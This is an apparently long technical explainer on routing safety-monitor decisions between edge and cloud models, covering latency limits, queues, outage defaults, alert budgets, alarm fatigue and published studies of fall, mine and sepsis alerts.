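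A local model can be slower than a cloud model. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) reports that, in a test of emergency landing decisions for drones, a model on the local network took 8.6 seconds on average, while the cloud models ranged from 3.8 to 25.8 seconds. A builder has to time both models on the actual hardware.

### Setting the limit from the event

The whole delay, including the time the gate takes, has to fit within the time between the first sign of an event and the harm, minus the time people need to respond.

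Near machinery, a monitor has only seconds to warn a worker. *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for underground coal mines that treats the first 1.5 metres around active equipment as a crush zone. A worker and a machine that start 8 metres apart and approach each other at 1.5 to 2 metres a second come within that distance in three to four seconds. If the worker needs one second to react, the system has two or three seconds to give a warning. Its language model takes 6.7 seconds to assess a scene, which is too slow. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) sets a limit of only 100 ms for a roadside unit that serves vehicles.

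A flood usually allows minutes. Suppose that water in an underpass rises by 1 cm a minute and becomes dangerous to cars at 30 cm. If a monitor detects the flood at 15 cm, 15 minutes remain before the water is dangerous. If closing the road takes ten of them, five are left for the software. A resident's fall allows less time. If a carer needs three minutes to reach the room, ten seconds of cloud delay lengthens the resident's wait by about 6%.

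The same camera may need more than one time limit, since choking leaves much less time than a fall. When the router can't tell which it is, it should use the shorter limit. Tuli, Casale and Roveri (2025), in *SELA*, built a similar router for chat assistants. A small predictor on the device scores how urgent and how complex each request is, then picks the cloud model with the best weighted sum of answer quality and speed. The predictor would also work for monitoring, but the weighted sum would not, because it lets an answer's quality make up for its being late.

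### The slowest answers

If nine cloud calls take one second and the tenth takes a minute, the mean is 6.9 seconds, but a system with a 30-second limit would still lose a tenth of its escalated events. The percentile to measure depends on the acceptable loss. To lose at most 1% of escalated events to delay, the home needs a 99th percentile response time within the limit. As with a recall claim, 299 consecutive requests within the limit support a rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. This test is much easier to run than a recall test because it can use uneventful clips, provided that the load is as heavy as it would be in an emergency.

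Averages are especially misleading for cascades, because they mix fast local answers with slow escalated ones. Burleigh measured response times on the marking task described earlier. With the GPT models, using the cascade instead of the large model every time cut the median from 3.4 seconds to 1.2, but the 95th percentile fell only from 11.2 seconds to 10.5.

CoSense-LLM aims to complete 95% of requests within 750 ms. Nearly half of its escalated requests take longer, but the system as a whole can still meet the target if the router escalates fewer than about one clip in ten. Akgul and colleagues note that escalation becomes more frequent when the sensors pick up fall-like patterns. The requests that miss the target are therefore likely to include the ones that matter most, so a builder should calculate the 95th percentile for escalated clips separately.

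On the poor connection, Akgul and colleagues' router kept more clips local and shortened its answers. This limited the delay, but the clips kept local did not get a second verdict. The data contained few true falls, and the researchers make no accuracy claims about them, so nobody knows how many falls this approach would cause the system to miss.

### Three orders of work

The router can run the edge model first and the cloud model only if needed. It can start both at once. Or it can raise a provisional alert on the edge model's verdict, which the cloud model then confirms or withdraws. Suppose that in the care home the edge model takes 2 seconds and the cloud 6, and that the router escalates 520 of the 8,000 daily clips, as it did with the threshold chosen earlier:

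| Order of work | Time to first alert for an escalated event | Cloud calls a day | False alerts a day from escalated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, then cloud | 8 s | 520 | About 10 |
| Both at once | 6 s | 8,000 | About 10 |
| Provisional alert | 2 s | 520 | About 520, of which the cloud withdraws about 510 |

Running the edge model first lowers the average delay only if

edge time < (1 − r) × cloud time,

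where r is the escalation rate. Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath (2026), in *SWARM-LLM*, built a system that fails this test. Their gateway asks one small local model, may then consult two others, and calls a large cloud model if doubt remains. Over 50 questions it sent 28% to the cloud and took 5.08 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 13.18. Sending every question straight to the cloud took 4.47 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 11.33. By the formula, the local work had to take less than 3.2 seconds. The figures imply that it took about 3.8, although a single small model needed only 1.05. The system was also right on just 25% of the questions with known answers, compared with 47.5% for the cloud model. Fifty questions are few, and with so small a sample the 95th percentile rests on the two or three slowest. All the local models ran on one desktop computer, so separate devices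 on a wireless network would probably have been slower still.

A fast first model leaves more time for escalation. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) screened text for a clinical assistant for violations such as exposed patient data or an unauthorised diagnosis. Their local classifier took 39 ms and the cloud model took 569 ms. With two thresholds, the router escalated 1.9% to 6.2% of texts and reached an accuracy of 99.4% to 99.7%, higher than either model alone. At those escalation rates, the average delay would be about 50 to 75 ms, while an escalated text would take about 610 ms.

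These figures come from a system that monitors an assistant's text, not a patient, and the test texts were synthetic, half of them violations. If violations were rare, the escalation rate would be close to the 0.6% to 3.6% found for harmless texts. Broyde and Joshi timed one request at a time, so their delays don't include time spent waiting in a queue.

Starting both models at once suits events that leave no time to run one after the other. In the care home, it would add 7,480 calls a day, which at the earlier fee of 0.05 per call equals the charge for 374 false alerts. It would save at most 20 a day, by removing the delay charge of 10 for each of two daily events. It would also upload every clip, including thousands that the edge model could have resolved inside the building.

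### Provisional alerts and who may withdraw them

Carers would not tolerate 520 calls a day if 510 were then cancelled, so provisional alerts make more sense for a narrow range of clips. Suppose that an alert withdrawn after six seconds is a tenth as bad as a needless visit. With the other values assumed earlier, alerting the carer before the cloud responds is better than waiting only when the probability of an event exceeds about 1%. At 1.5%, the router would alert without consulting the cloud at all, so provisional alerts are useful only between those two probabilities.

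The provisional step is worth taking over a wider range of probabilities if it disturbs people less. If it disturbed them a hundredth as much as a needless visit, it would be worth taking above about 0.1%. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog that asks the resident "Are you okay?" when its camera or microphone picks up signs of trouble. It waits up to 60 seconds and raises the alarm if there is no answer. Further signs shorten the wait to 40 or 20 seconds, and it never gets longer again. The countdown continues even if the signs disappear, because a person who has left the camera's view may still be on the floor.

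The timing worked as designed in 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, in which a single researcher acted out the emergencies. When the researcher fell and then lay still, the alarm came after 27 seconds on average, compared with 60 for a fall alone. Meng and colleagues did not test for false alarms. Lying down or closing one's eyes for five seconds starts a countdown, so care home residents who sleep through the question at night would set off false alarms in nearly every room.

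The cloud model's power to withdraw local alerts should also be limited. Broyde and Joshi also simulated a router with a single threshold, which cleared low-scoring texts and sent the rest to the cloud model for a final decision. The local classifier alone missed 9 of 500 violations. The combination missed 16, because the router still cleared those 9 and the cloud model overturned 7 correct detections. Six of those 7 had local scores of at least 0.917. Adding a second threshold, above which the local alert stands without cloud review, prevented most of these reversals. A monitor should also have this second threshold, even if waiting for the cloud model would hold nobody up.

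### Calling the cloud when the scene changes

A system that watches continuously also has to decide how often to escalate. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one approach in a driving simulator in *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving*. A small model in the car rates the urgency of the scene on a four-step scale. The car calls a model in the cloud whenever the urgency rises. While a hazard persists, it calls again, leaving at least three seconds between calls. It also calls whenever ten seconds have passed without a call. In the meantime, the car slows or stops without cloud advice, which is a provisional action as defined above. The cloud model then advises on the next action, such as changing lanes around roadworks.

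In the main test, this policy completed all 40 runs with 183 cloud calls, while a car that called about every three seconds needed 399. In a second test on roadworks, both policies completed 47 of 60 runs, but on a normal connection the selective policy took 7.4 seconds to change lanes, compared with 5.5 for the regular one. With an extra second of network delay and 10% of messages lost, the times rose to 11.2 and 7.5 seconds. The study used one simulated town and scripted 30-second runs, and half of the main runs had informed the design. The car that called regularly also had no onboard language model, so the schedule alone may not explain the difference.

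A slower version of the ten-second rule is worth adopting because it does not depend on the edge model detecting anything. Sending one picture from each of the care home's 64 rooms to the cloud every hour would add 1,536 calls a day. At the cloud model's 2% false positive rate, these calls would raise about 30 more false alerts a day. They could also find a resident whose fall did not trigger the gate, though possibly an hour late.

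### Queues and widespread emergencies

The delays so far assume a cloud service with little else to do. The simplest model of a busy one is the M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive independently at random, one server handles them in order, and handling times vary around an average. If requests arrive at rate λ and the server can handle μ in the same unit of time, the mean time from arrival to answer is

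W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The 95th percentile is about three times the mean. For a service that can handle 30 clips a minute:

| Arrivals a minute | Mean time | 95th percentile | Share taking over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 2% |
| 15 | 4 s | 12 s | 8% |
| 24 | 10 s | 30 s | 37% |
| 27 | 20 s | 60 s | 61% |
| 30 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Going from 24 to 27 arrivals a minute doubles the delay. A service that runs at 90% of its capacity looks cost-efficient but has almost no room for a surge in arrivals.

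A single emergency can overload the cloud by making many cameras escalate at once. Suppose a city has 160 street cameras and grades one image a minute from each, and the cloud can process 30 images a minute. If the router escalates 4% of images on a dry day, 6.4 reach the cloud each minute. In a storm the rate might rise to 25%, about what HydroReasoner's router escalated on the Tianjin cameras, which would send 40 images a minute. After ten minutes, 100 images are waiting and a new one takes more than three minutes to get through. When the storm passes, the queue needs another four minutes to clear. The formula would not have predicted this backlog, because it assumes that cameras escalate independently of one another.

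Bad images add to the load. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dirty lens or a corrupted frame also lowers the edge model's confidence, so the router sends the cloud pictures that no model can grade. They suggest checking sharpness, brightness and obstruction before the edge model runs, but have not tested this. The system should report images that fail these checks as faults rather than discarding them, since a camera under water also produces a dark, blurred picture.

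When the queue grows, a router can first send the clips most likely to show an event, and replace an old image from a camera with a newer one. It can also lower the threshold for alerting at once, which follows from the cost rule when delay becomes more harmful. All of these require the router to know the current waiting time.

Dropping requests is a risky way to limit delay. When CoSense-LLM's edge device reaches its limit, the scheduler drops small batches of work to keep delays steady. A dropped clip has no recorded delay, so the delay percentiles improve as the system drops more clips. The builder should count every dropped or unanswered clip as late.

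### When no answer comes

A slow service, a dead connection and an unreadable reply all leave the router without a second verdict. Unreadable replies are not rare. In the mine system, the software could not parse the language model's output in three of the test scenarios, even after two retries.

The most dangerous default is to raise no alert, and this can happen by accident. A program that searches an empty reply for the word "event" may file the clip as "no event". Defaulting to an alert is safer for the resident but can overwhelm the staff. With a ten-second timeout and 6 arrivals a minute, the service in the table would cause one default alert every nine minutes across all the sites that share it. At the emergency rate of 27 arrivals a minute, it would cause 16 a minute, when staff are busiest. Abstaining instead sends the clip to a review queue, which helps only if someone is reading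 it.

No single default suits every clip, but the router still has the edge model's probability and can apply the outage thresholds derived earlier to choose between silence, review and an alert. The timeout should leave whoever receives the case enough time to handle it within the time limit.

Retrying often makes delays worse. If the router in the example resent every clip that timed out while 27 were arriving each minute, and the service kept processing the originals, the load would rise to 43 a minute, far above capacity. Ma and colleagues' car waits five seconds and does not retry. It also discards advice after two seconds, or five for a lane change, because the traffic will have changed. A late "event" verdict on a stored clip, however, should still ring the handset because the resident may still be on the floor, while a late "no event" verdict achieves little if the carer is already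 at the door.

During a long outage, the edge model has to be good enough by itself. The roadside example in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* assumes an accuracy of 96% for the full cloud model, about 87% for the local one and a required minimum of 85%, so the local model meets the requirement by about two percentage points. A service with no local model would be down until the link returned. When SWARM-LLM can't reach the cloud, it uses its local models and may refuse to answer risky questions. A monitor should refuse only if the case then goes to a person. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot controller that tolerates the delays its developers tested but would still need timestamps and a local policy for a prolonged disconnection.

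Staff also need to know when there is an outage. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a system actively report its failures rather than appear to be working normally, although they did not test power or link failures. The usual tool is a heartbeat, a short message that each device sends at fixed intervals. If every camera sends one each minute and three missing messages raise a fault, staff learn of a failed camera within about four minutes. If monitoring failed across the whole home for an eight-hour night and nobody noticed, the system would miss 0.67 emergencies on average.

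A heartbeat signal from a camera shows only that the camera has power and a connection. A better test is to play a recorded fall through the whole path once a day and check that a handset rings. The fault warning must also have a separate connection out of the building, because it cannot travel over the one that has failed. In Meng and colleagues' robot, the alert channels run independently, so a failed email does not delay the siren.

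### Alarms that never wait for a model

Some conditions are clear enough that no language model needs to confirm them. The mine system of Ranasinghe and colleagues checks five fixed rules on every frame, four times a second. The rules raise an alarm if, for example, a person is within 1.5 metres of active equipment or the two will collide within three seconds. Locating people and machines takes 85 ms, and checking the rules then takes less than a millisecond. A language model on the same computer examines the scene every ten seconds, taking 6.7 seconds each time. The model could therefore take almost 17 seconds to report a hazard that appears just after an examination begins, compared with about a third of a second for the rules. The model can add warnings but cannot delay or cancel a rule's alarm.

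The rules caught 65 of 115 test hazards. The language model found 22 more, mostly hazards that depend on context, such as an unexpected obstacle in a machine's path. A further step that retrieves records of earlier scenes found another 20, for a total of 107.

The rules caught every hazard they were meant to catch and raised no false alarms in normal operation. This is limited evidence that they would work in a real mine, because Ranasinghe and colleagues created the hazards in a simulator or by inserting scanned people and machines into scans of a real tunnel, often at exactly the distances the rules check. In a working mine, dust or a roof support could hide a worker from the sensors, and the distance rules cannot protect someone the system has not located. The tests ran on a workstation and involved no cloud model.

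Ma and colleagues also keep emergency braking separate from both of their models. The brakes apply when the gap falls to five metres or a collision is 1.5 seconds away. In their simulator, the braking system received the exact positions of all obstacles, which no real car has.

The care home's equivalent is the call button, which should ring the handset directly even if every model is down. An automatic rule should do the same only if it rarely triggers without cause, since nothing checks the alert before a carer sets out. The loud-thud rule suggested earlier would not qualify, because sending 50 uneventful clips a day to the cloud would cost little, but responding to 50 false alarms would exhaust the carers.

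## Limiting alerts to what people can answer

An alert helps only if a carer is free to answer it and still trusts the handset. The care home's edge model, acting alone, raises about 80 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these take 13.3 hours of staff time. Managers can avoid this by first deciding how much staff time they can spare, then calculating how many alerts fit into it.

### An alert budget

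Suppose carers can spare T minutes a day for alerts. If there are N emergencies a day, each taking t₁ minutes, and a false alarm takes t₀ minutes, the home can afford

false alarms per day ≤ (T − N · t₁) / t₀.

Two emergencies of 30 minutes each take up one of the two available hours, leaving time for six false alarms. Across 7,998 uneventful clips, six false alarms is a false positive rate of 0.075%, compared with the edge model's 1%. The router described earlier comes closer to this limit, but it still raises about ten false alerts a day from the clips it escalates, plus any it raises without sending the clip to the cloud.

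The total number of false alarms also determines whether a carer is free when an emergency begins. If a single carer answers all 80 false alarms, they are busy with them for 56% of the day, and more than half of all emergencies begin during that time. With six false alarms, they are busy for 4% of the day. A home with fewer carers at night needs a separate, smaller alert budget for the night shift.

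Process industries have benchmarks for alarm rates. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, and IEC 62682, its international counterpart, are usually quoted for an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator. An operator can manage at most about two alarms in ten minutes, and more than ten counts as a flood. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, gives a similar long-term average. These figures are guidance, and each plant sets its own targets and measures its alarms against them. The standards are firmer about what qualifies as an alarm. It must require a timely response, which the plant has to define in advance.

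The care home's 82 alerts a day, one every 18 minutes, would easily meet the rate benchmark. But a carer has to walk to the room to deal with an alert, while a plant operator can often deal with an alarm from a console. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many alarms are real, so a system with 2% precision can meet it.

IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, requires manufacturers to rank alarm conditions by how serious the possible harm is and how soon it could happen, and it specifies how alarms of each rank look and sound. It doesn't set a maximum number of alarms per shift or a minimum precision. A compliant device can still overwhelm staff, so the home has to set those limits itself.

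### How false alarms slow the response

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to answer alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured it by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital. They classified each alarm by whether it called for any intervention or consultation. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in.

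| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical alarms that needed action | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Median response time | 3.3 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The difference between the two columns is weak evidence of fatigue, because intensive-care nurses had fewer, sicker patients. A comparison within each unit is more informative. Bonafide and colleagues grouped alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours (under 30, 30 to 79, or 80 and over). Response times rose from group to group in both units, and the gap was widest among the slowest responses, which matter most for a monitor with a time limit.

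The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient's monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be busy for other reasons. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and all the filming took place on weekdays in the daytime. The results can't show how carers would respond to the much lower rate of 80 false alarms a day across 64 rooms, although the ward's share of useful alarms (1%) was close to the care home's (2%).

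In a later study at a children's hospital, also led by Bonafide, the mean response time was over ten minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response time rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple it over eight hours if the effect compounds. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others, so they were evidently judging which alarms were likely to matter. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may slow responses more than exposure over the previous few hours does.

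Someone who responds slowly to an alert may have reasonably but wrongly guessed that it could wait. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment. Survey findings are consistent with this but rely on nurses' own accounts. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports average fatigue scores of 27.6 where under 30% of alarms were non-actionable and 35.4 where over 70% were. A review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

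A more sensitive monitor can perform worse overall if its extra false alarms tire the carers who answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that carers answer 75% of alerts in time when there are 80 false alarms a day, and 95% when there are six. A monitor that detects 90% of emergencies with 80 false alarms a day then has an event recall of 68%, while one that detects 80% with six false alarms a day reaches 76%. To find the better setting, a builder needs both the model's test results and the share of alerts answered in time, which has to come from the handset log.

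### Ways to cut alerts, and what each can hide

Every method of reducing alerts works by withholding some of them, and some of those will be real:

| Method | An event it can hide |
|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | A second resident falls in the same room |
| Silence a room after an alert (a cooldown) | The resident falls again after the carer leaves |
| Require repeated detections | A brief event, or one that the camera sees clearly only once |
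| Assign priority levels | A serious event with a middling score, on a list nobody reads |
| Cap alerts per hour | Whatever happens after the cap, including most of a widespread emergency |
| Ask a second model | An event that the second model fails to recognise |

Four of these are simple enough to calculate for the care home. The next table assumes that alerts arrive at random and that the cloud model's errors are independent of the edge model's:

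| Method | False alarms a day | Emergencies that raise an alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90% | 2% |
| Six-hour cooldown per room | 61 | 68% | 2% |
| Cap of four alerts an hour | 69 | 77% | 2% |
| Two detections in a row, all independent | 0.8 | 81% | 67% |
| Two in a row, half the false alarms with a lasting cause | 40 | 81% | 4% |
| Review of every alert by the cloud model | 1.6 | 86% | 52% |

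The cooldown does badly here because it ignores the content of the clip, so it removes real and false alerts in equal proportion. Each room raises 1.28 alerts a day, and each alert that gets through blocks further alerts from that room for six hours, so a room is silent for 0.32 / 1.32, or 24%, of the time. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour cooldown on hospital sepsis alerts and likewise found that the number of alerts fell substantially but the share that were right stayed low.

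Hospitals have a better case for long cooldowns. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a deterioration monitor that pages staff and then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. The patient's condition persists, and the staff who answered the page already know about it, whereas each fall is a new event. For the care home, a ten-minute cooldown would stop one thud from ringing the handset repeatedly and would silence each room for less than 1% of the day. The cooldown should start when a carer confirms having checked the room, because otherwise an unanswered alert would prevent its own reminder.

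Merging alerts is safer when it groups them without deleting any. Two alerts from a shared bedroom can appear as one entry on the handset, but the entry should show "two detections", and the handset should ring again if the second alert comes from a different bed.

The cap's 14% loss comes from ordinary random variation around an average of 3.4 alerts an hour. The software can't reserve slots for the most likely emergencies, because it has to decide on each alert before it knows what other alerts will come that hour. If a home sets an hourly cap, as the thermal fall screener does for its reviews, any alerts above it should go to a second person.

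Priority levels depend on staff believing them, and the quick response to lethal heart rhythms suggests that staff can. The RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey use three levels for a score that predicts deterioration. Their team chose the levels after adjusting the tool for oversensitivity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A score of 60 or more sends a red alert to a rapid response team, critical-care staff who can be called to any bed. When a patient deteriorates quickly, there may be little time to help once the score nears 60. The hospitals are now studying rapidly rising scores to catch such patients earlier.

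An alert should also give the carer enough information to prioritize it. The phones in Bonafide and colleagues' study showed a room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse could not tell a loose sensor from a failing heart without going to look.

Review by the cloud model looks far better than a cooldown or a cap, but it shows how the budget and the cost rule can conflict. It would lose 0.09 emergencies a day, or one every 11 days, and save 78 false alarms a day, about 870 for each emergency lost. If one missed event counts as much as 1,000 false alerts, as assumed earlier, the review does more harm than good even before counting fees and delay. That weighting, however, leaves out alarm fatigue. Having fewer false alarms would make up for the lost emergencies if it raised the share of alerts answered in time by a little over 5%, say from 90% to 95%.

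### Requiring two detections in a row

The home could ring the handset only if the edge model labels two successive clips as an event. If the model detects a real fall in each clip with probability 0.9 and the two detections are independent, it detects the fall in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The home would then miss 0.38 emergencies a day instead of 0.2. The model would mislabel an uneventful scene as an event twice with probability 0.01 × 0.01, which leaves 0.8 false alarms a day.

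False alarms are unlikely to be independent from one clip to the next. A rolled-up duvet on the floor that looks like a person in the first clip will look like one in the second too. If half the 80 false alarms have causes that last from one clip to the next, 40 remain after the second look and precision rises only to 4%. Carers can remove many such causes if they record what they find on each visit. Engineers in industrial plants similarly list the most frequent alarms and repair whatever sets them off.

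The model's results on two clips of a real fall aren't independent either. It will probably detect the fall in both clips if the resident lies in plain view and miss it in both if a bed hides them, which would keep sensitivity above 81%. An event that ends or changes quickly, such as a cry for help followed by silence, would push sensitivity lower. The wake gate also responds to change, so a resident who lies still after falling may never trigger a second clip. The software has to record one without waiting for the gate.

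The rule can also require an event to last for a set time before it triggers an alert. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second wait would have prevented nearly all of those but delayed every longer alarm by 30 seconds. The durations don't show how many of the short alarms were real. A baby who repeatedly stops breathing for a few seconds would also set off short alarms, and a simple timer would hide that pattern.

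Requiring two detections out of three is less strict, but it does not solve the duvet problem. If the clips are independent, sensitivity rises to 97% and the home gets about 2.4 false alarms a day. The edge model must judge at least two clips each time the gate fires, or 16,000 a day, because a fall missed in one clip can still count if it is detected in the next two.

### Suppressing false alerts with a second system

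Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, describe a more elaborate second review, meant to sit between an existing home-monitoring service and its clinical staff. It has five stages:

1. Assemble the patient's record, labelling each value by its source: device, patient, health record or language-model inference.
2. Detect readings outside their limits.
3. Send each candidate alert to one or more of six specialist "agents", which cover loose probes, movement, fast and slow heart rates, chronic lung disease and night-time patterns.
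4. Have each specialist recommend suppressing the alert or passing it on.
5. Combine the recommendations into a final decision.

The "specialists" in the tested version were fixed rules. One treats an oxygen saturation of 86% or more as acceptable for a patient with chronic lung disease. The design also excludes values inferred by a language model from decisions to suppress alerts. The results therefore give no evidence about how well language models suppress alerts.

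Misro and colleagues generated 98 synthetic cases from known patterns of false alarm. The system correctly suppressed 82 (83.7%) and passed 16 to staff. They call these 16 false escalations, and in the care home they would be false alerts. Nine came from 30 cases that required the system to resolve conflicts between specialists. Six came from 11 cases that combined a possible probe fault with movement or a medical condition, and one was an isolated fast heart rate. In seven of the 16, the device reported only a general system flag that did not identify the problem. The system passes the alert on in such ambiguous cases, which is the safer default.

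The test did not measure missed events, because every case was a false alarm. A program that suppressed everything would have scored 100%. The rules could plausibly suppress alerts for real events. Someone who collapses may pull off the probe, and a patient with lung disease whose saturation drops from 93% to 87% in an hour may be in trouble while still above the limit. Misro and colleagues argue that their design prevents a language model's mistake from suppressing a true event, but a faulty device flag or a patient's wrong answer could still suppress one.

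The planned trial will use 200 real cases. Its listed success criteria cover false escalations, conflicts between specialists and speed, but not missed events. A buyer should also ask for results on real deteriorations. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting 59 out of 59 would support a recall of 95%.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used automated alerts on a much larger scale, though the systems below are conventional statistical models, not language models. The Epic Sepsis Model, supplied with a widely used American health-record system, estimates patients' risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations,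 according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Of the about 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%.

The high alert rate did not produce high sensitivity. Epic, the developer, had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

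Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, and it adopted Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, setting each to catch 60% of the sepsis cases analysed:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
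|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision, per encounter | 7–14% | 13–26% |

At Michigan, version 2 at this setting would flag about 19% of encounters, close to the 18% in the earlier study, while catching 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The two studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. The 60% also excludes septic patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and so had no usable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the 60% to 42%.

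Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so copying another hospital's threshold could greatly change the numbers of alerts and missed cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Whether alerts save lives

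There is some evidence that the deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas benefit patients. Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, which updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. After adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, with no significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

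The hospitals also block an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid-response or sepsis alert within the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). Because the hospitals introduced these rules with the rest of the programme, the study can't show whether the rules helped or blocked alerts for patients who needed attention.

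A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the notifications drove the fall in deaths, though Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Staff training, other treatments or a change in which patients reached the high-risk group could also have lowered the death rate. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.76, so adjusting for known differences between patients removed about a quarter of the apparent effect, and unknown differences may remain. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts.

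Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes one study in which deaths fell among patients whose scores triggered alerts, but also among patients whose scores triggered none. Something other than the alerts probably contributed to both declines.

Studies with better designs also find benefits, which makes a real effect at RWJBarnabas more plausible. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with similar patients just below it. Among 9,938 patients at one hospital, it linked the intervention to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid-response calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac or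 respiratory arrests. The study counted rapid-response calls as bad outcomes, but at RWJBarnabas they were part of the treatment, so the two results don't measure the same benefit.

The strongest design assigns the alerts at random. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of a different warning system, which analyses notes and records as nurses enter them. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in units assigned to the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. A chain of care homes could draw lots for which homes get its monitors first, then compare the time until help arrives.

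## Finding out why rare events are missed

To reduce missed events, the builder has to find some and work out what caused each one. When a carer finds a resident on the floor without an alert, replaying the recording usually narrows down the cause:

| Cause | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The gate did not wake | The sensors were recording, but no clip exists for that time |
| The view was blocked | A person watching the clip cannot see the fall either |
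| The event type is new to the system | The system catches most falls but almost none of one kind |
| The prompt is too cautious | The model's explanation describes a fall, but its verdict is "no event" |
| The edge model is confidently wrong | The fall is easy to see, but its score is far below the escalation threshold |
| Both models share a blind spot | The cloud model also answers "no event" when given the clip |

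Some misses show several of these signs. For example, a cautious prompt also lowers the score, so the builder should change one thing at a time when replaying a clip. Checking the gate requires keeping the continuous recording for a few days.

### What a thermal camera missed

Junca and Junca's thermal-camera study from October 2026 shows several of these causes. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Google's cloud, which reviewed every clip once without a router. The clips came from two sets of recordings. The first was a public laboratory dataset in which six adults staged falls in front of a thermal camera of only 32 × 24 pixels. Junca and Junca cut 438 falls and 563 windows without a fall from it. The second came from their own prototype, which recorded an occupied room for eight days with a sharper camera and a microphone.

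The study compared the prompt in use, the same prompt without one cautionary sentence, and two conventional detectors. One was a hand-written rule that flags a warm shape dropping, and the other was a classifier trained on data from four of the six people in the laboratory set.

| | Prompt in use | One sentence removed | Descent rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory falls detected, two held-out people | 69% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
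| Staged home falls in view | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Staged home falls hidden from the camera | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Clips of ordinary living called a fall | 0 of 395 | 0 of 73 | 76 of 395 | 45 of 395 |
| False alarms per day | 0 | 0 | 23.9 | 14.2 |

The laboratory percentages exclude falls from bed. The conventional detectors did best in the laboratory, but they raised 14 false alarms a day from one room, which no household would tolerate.

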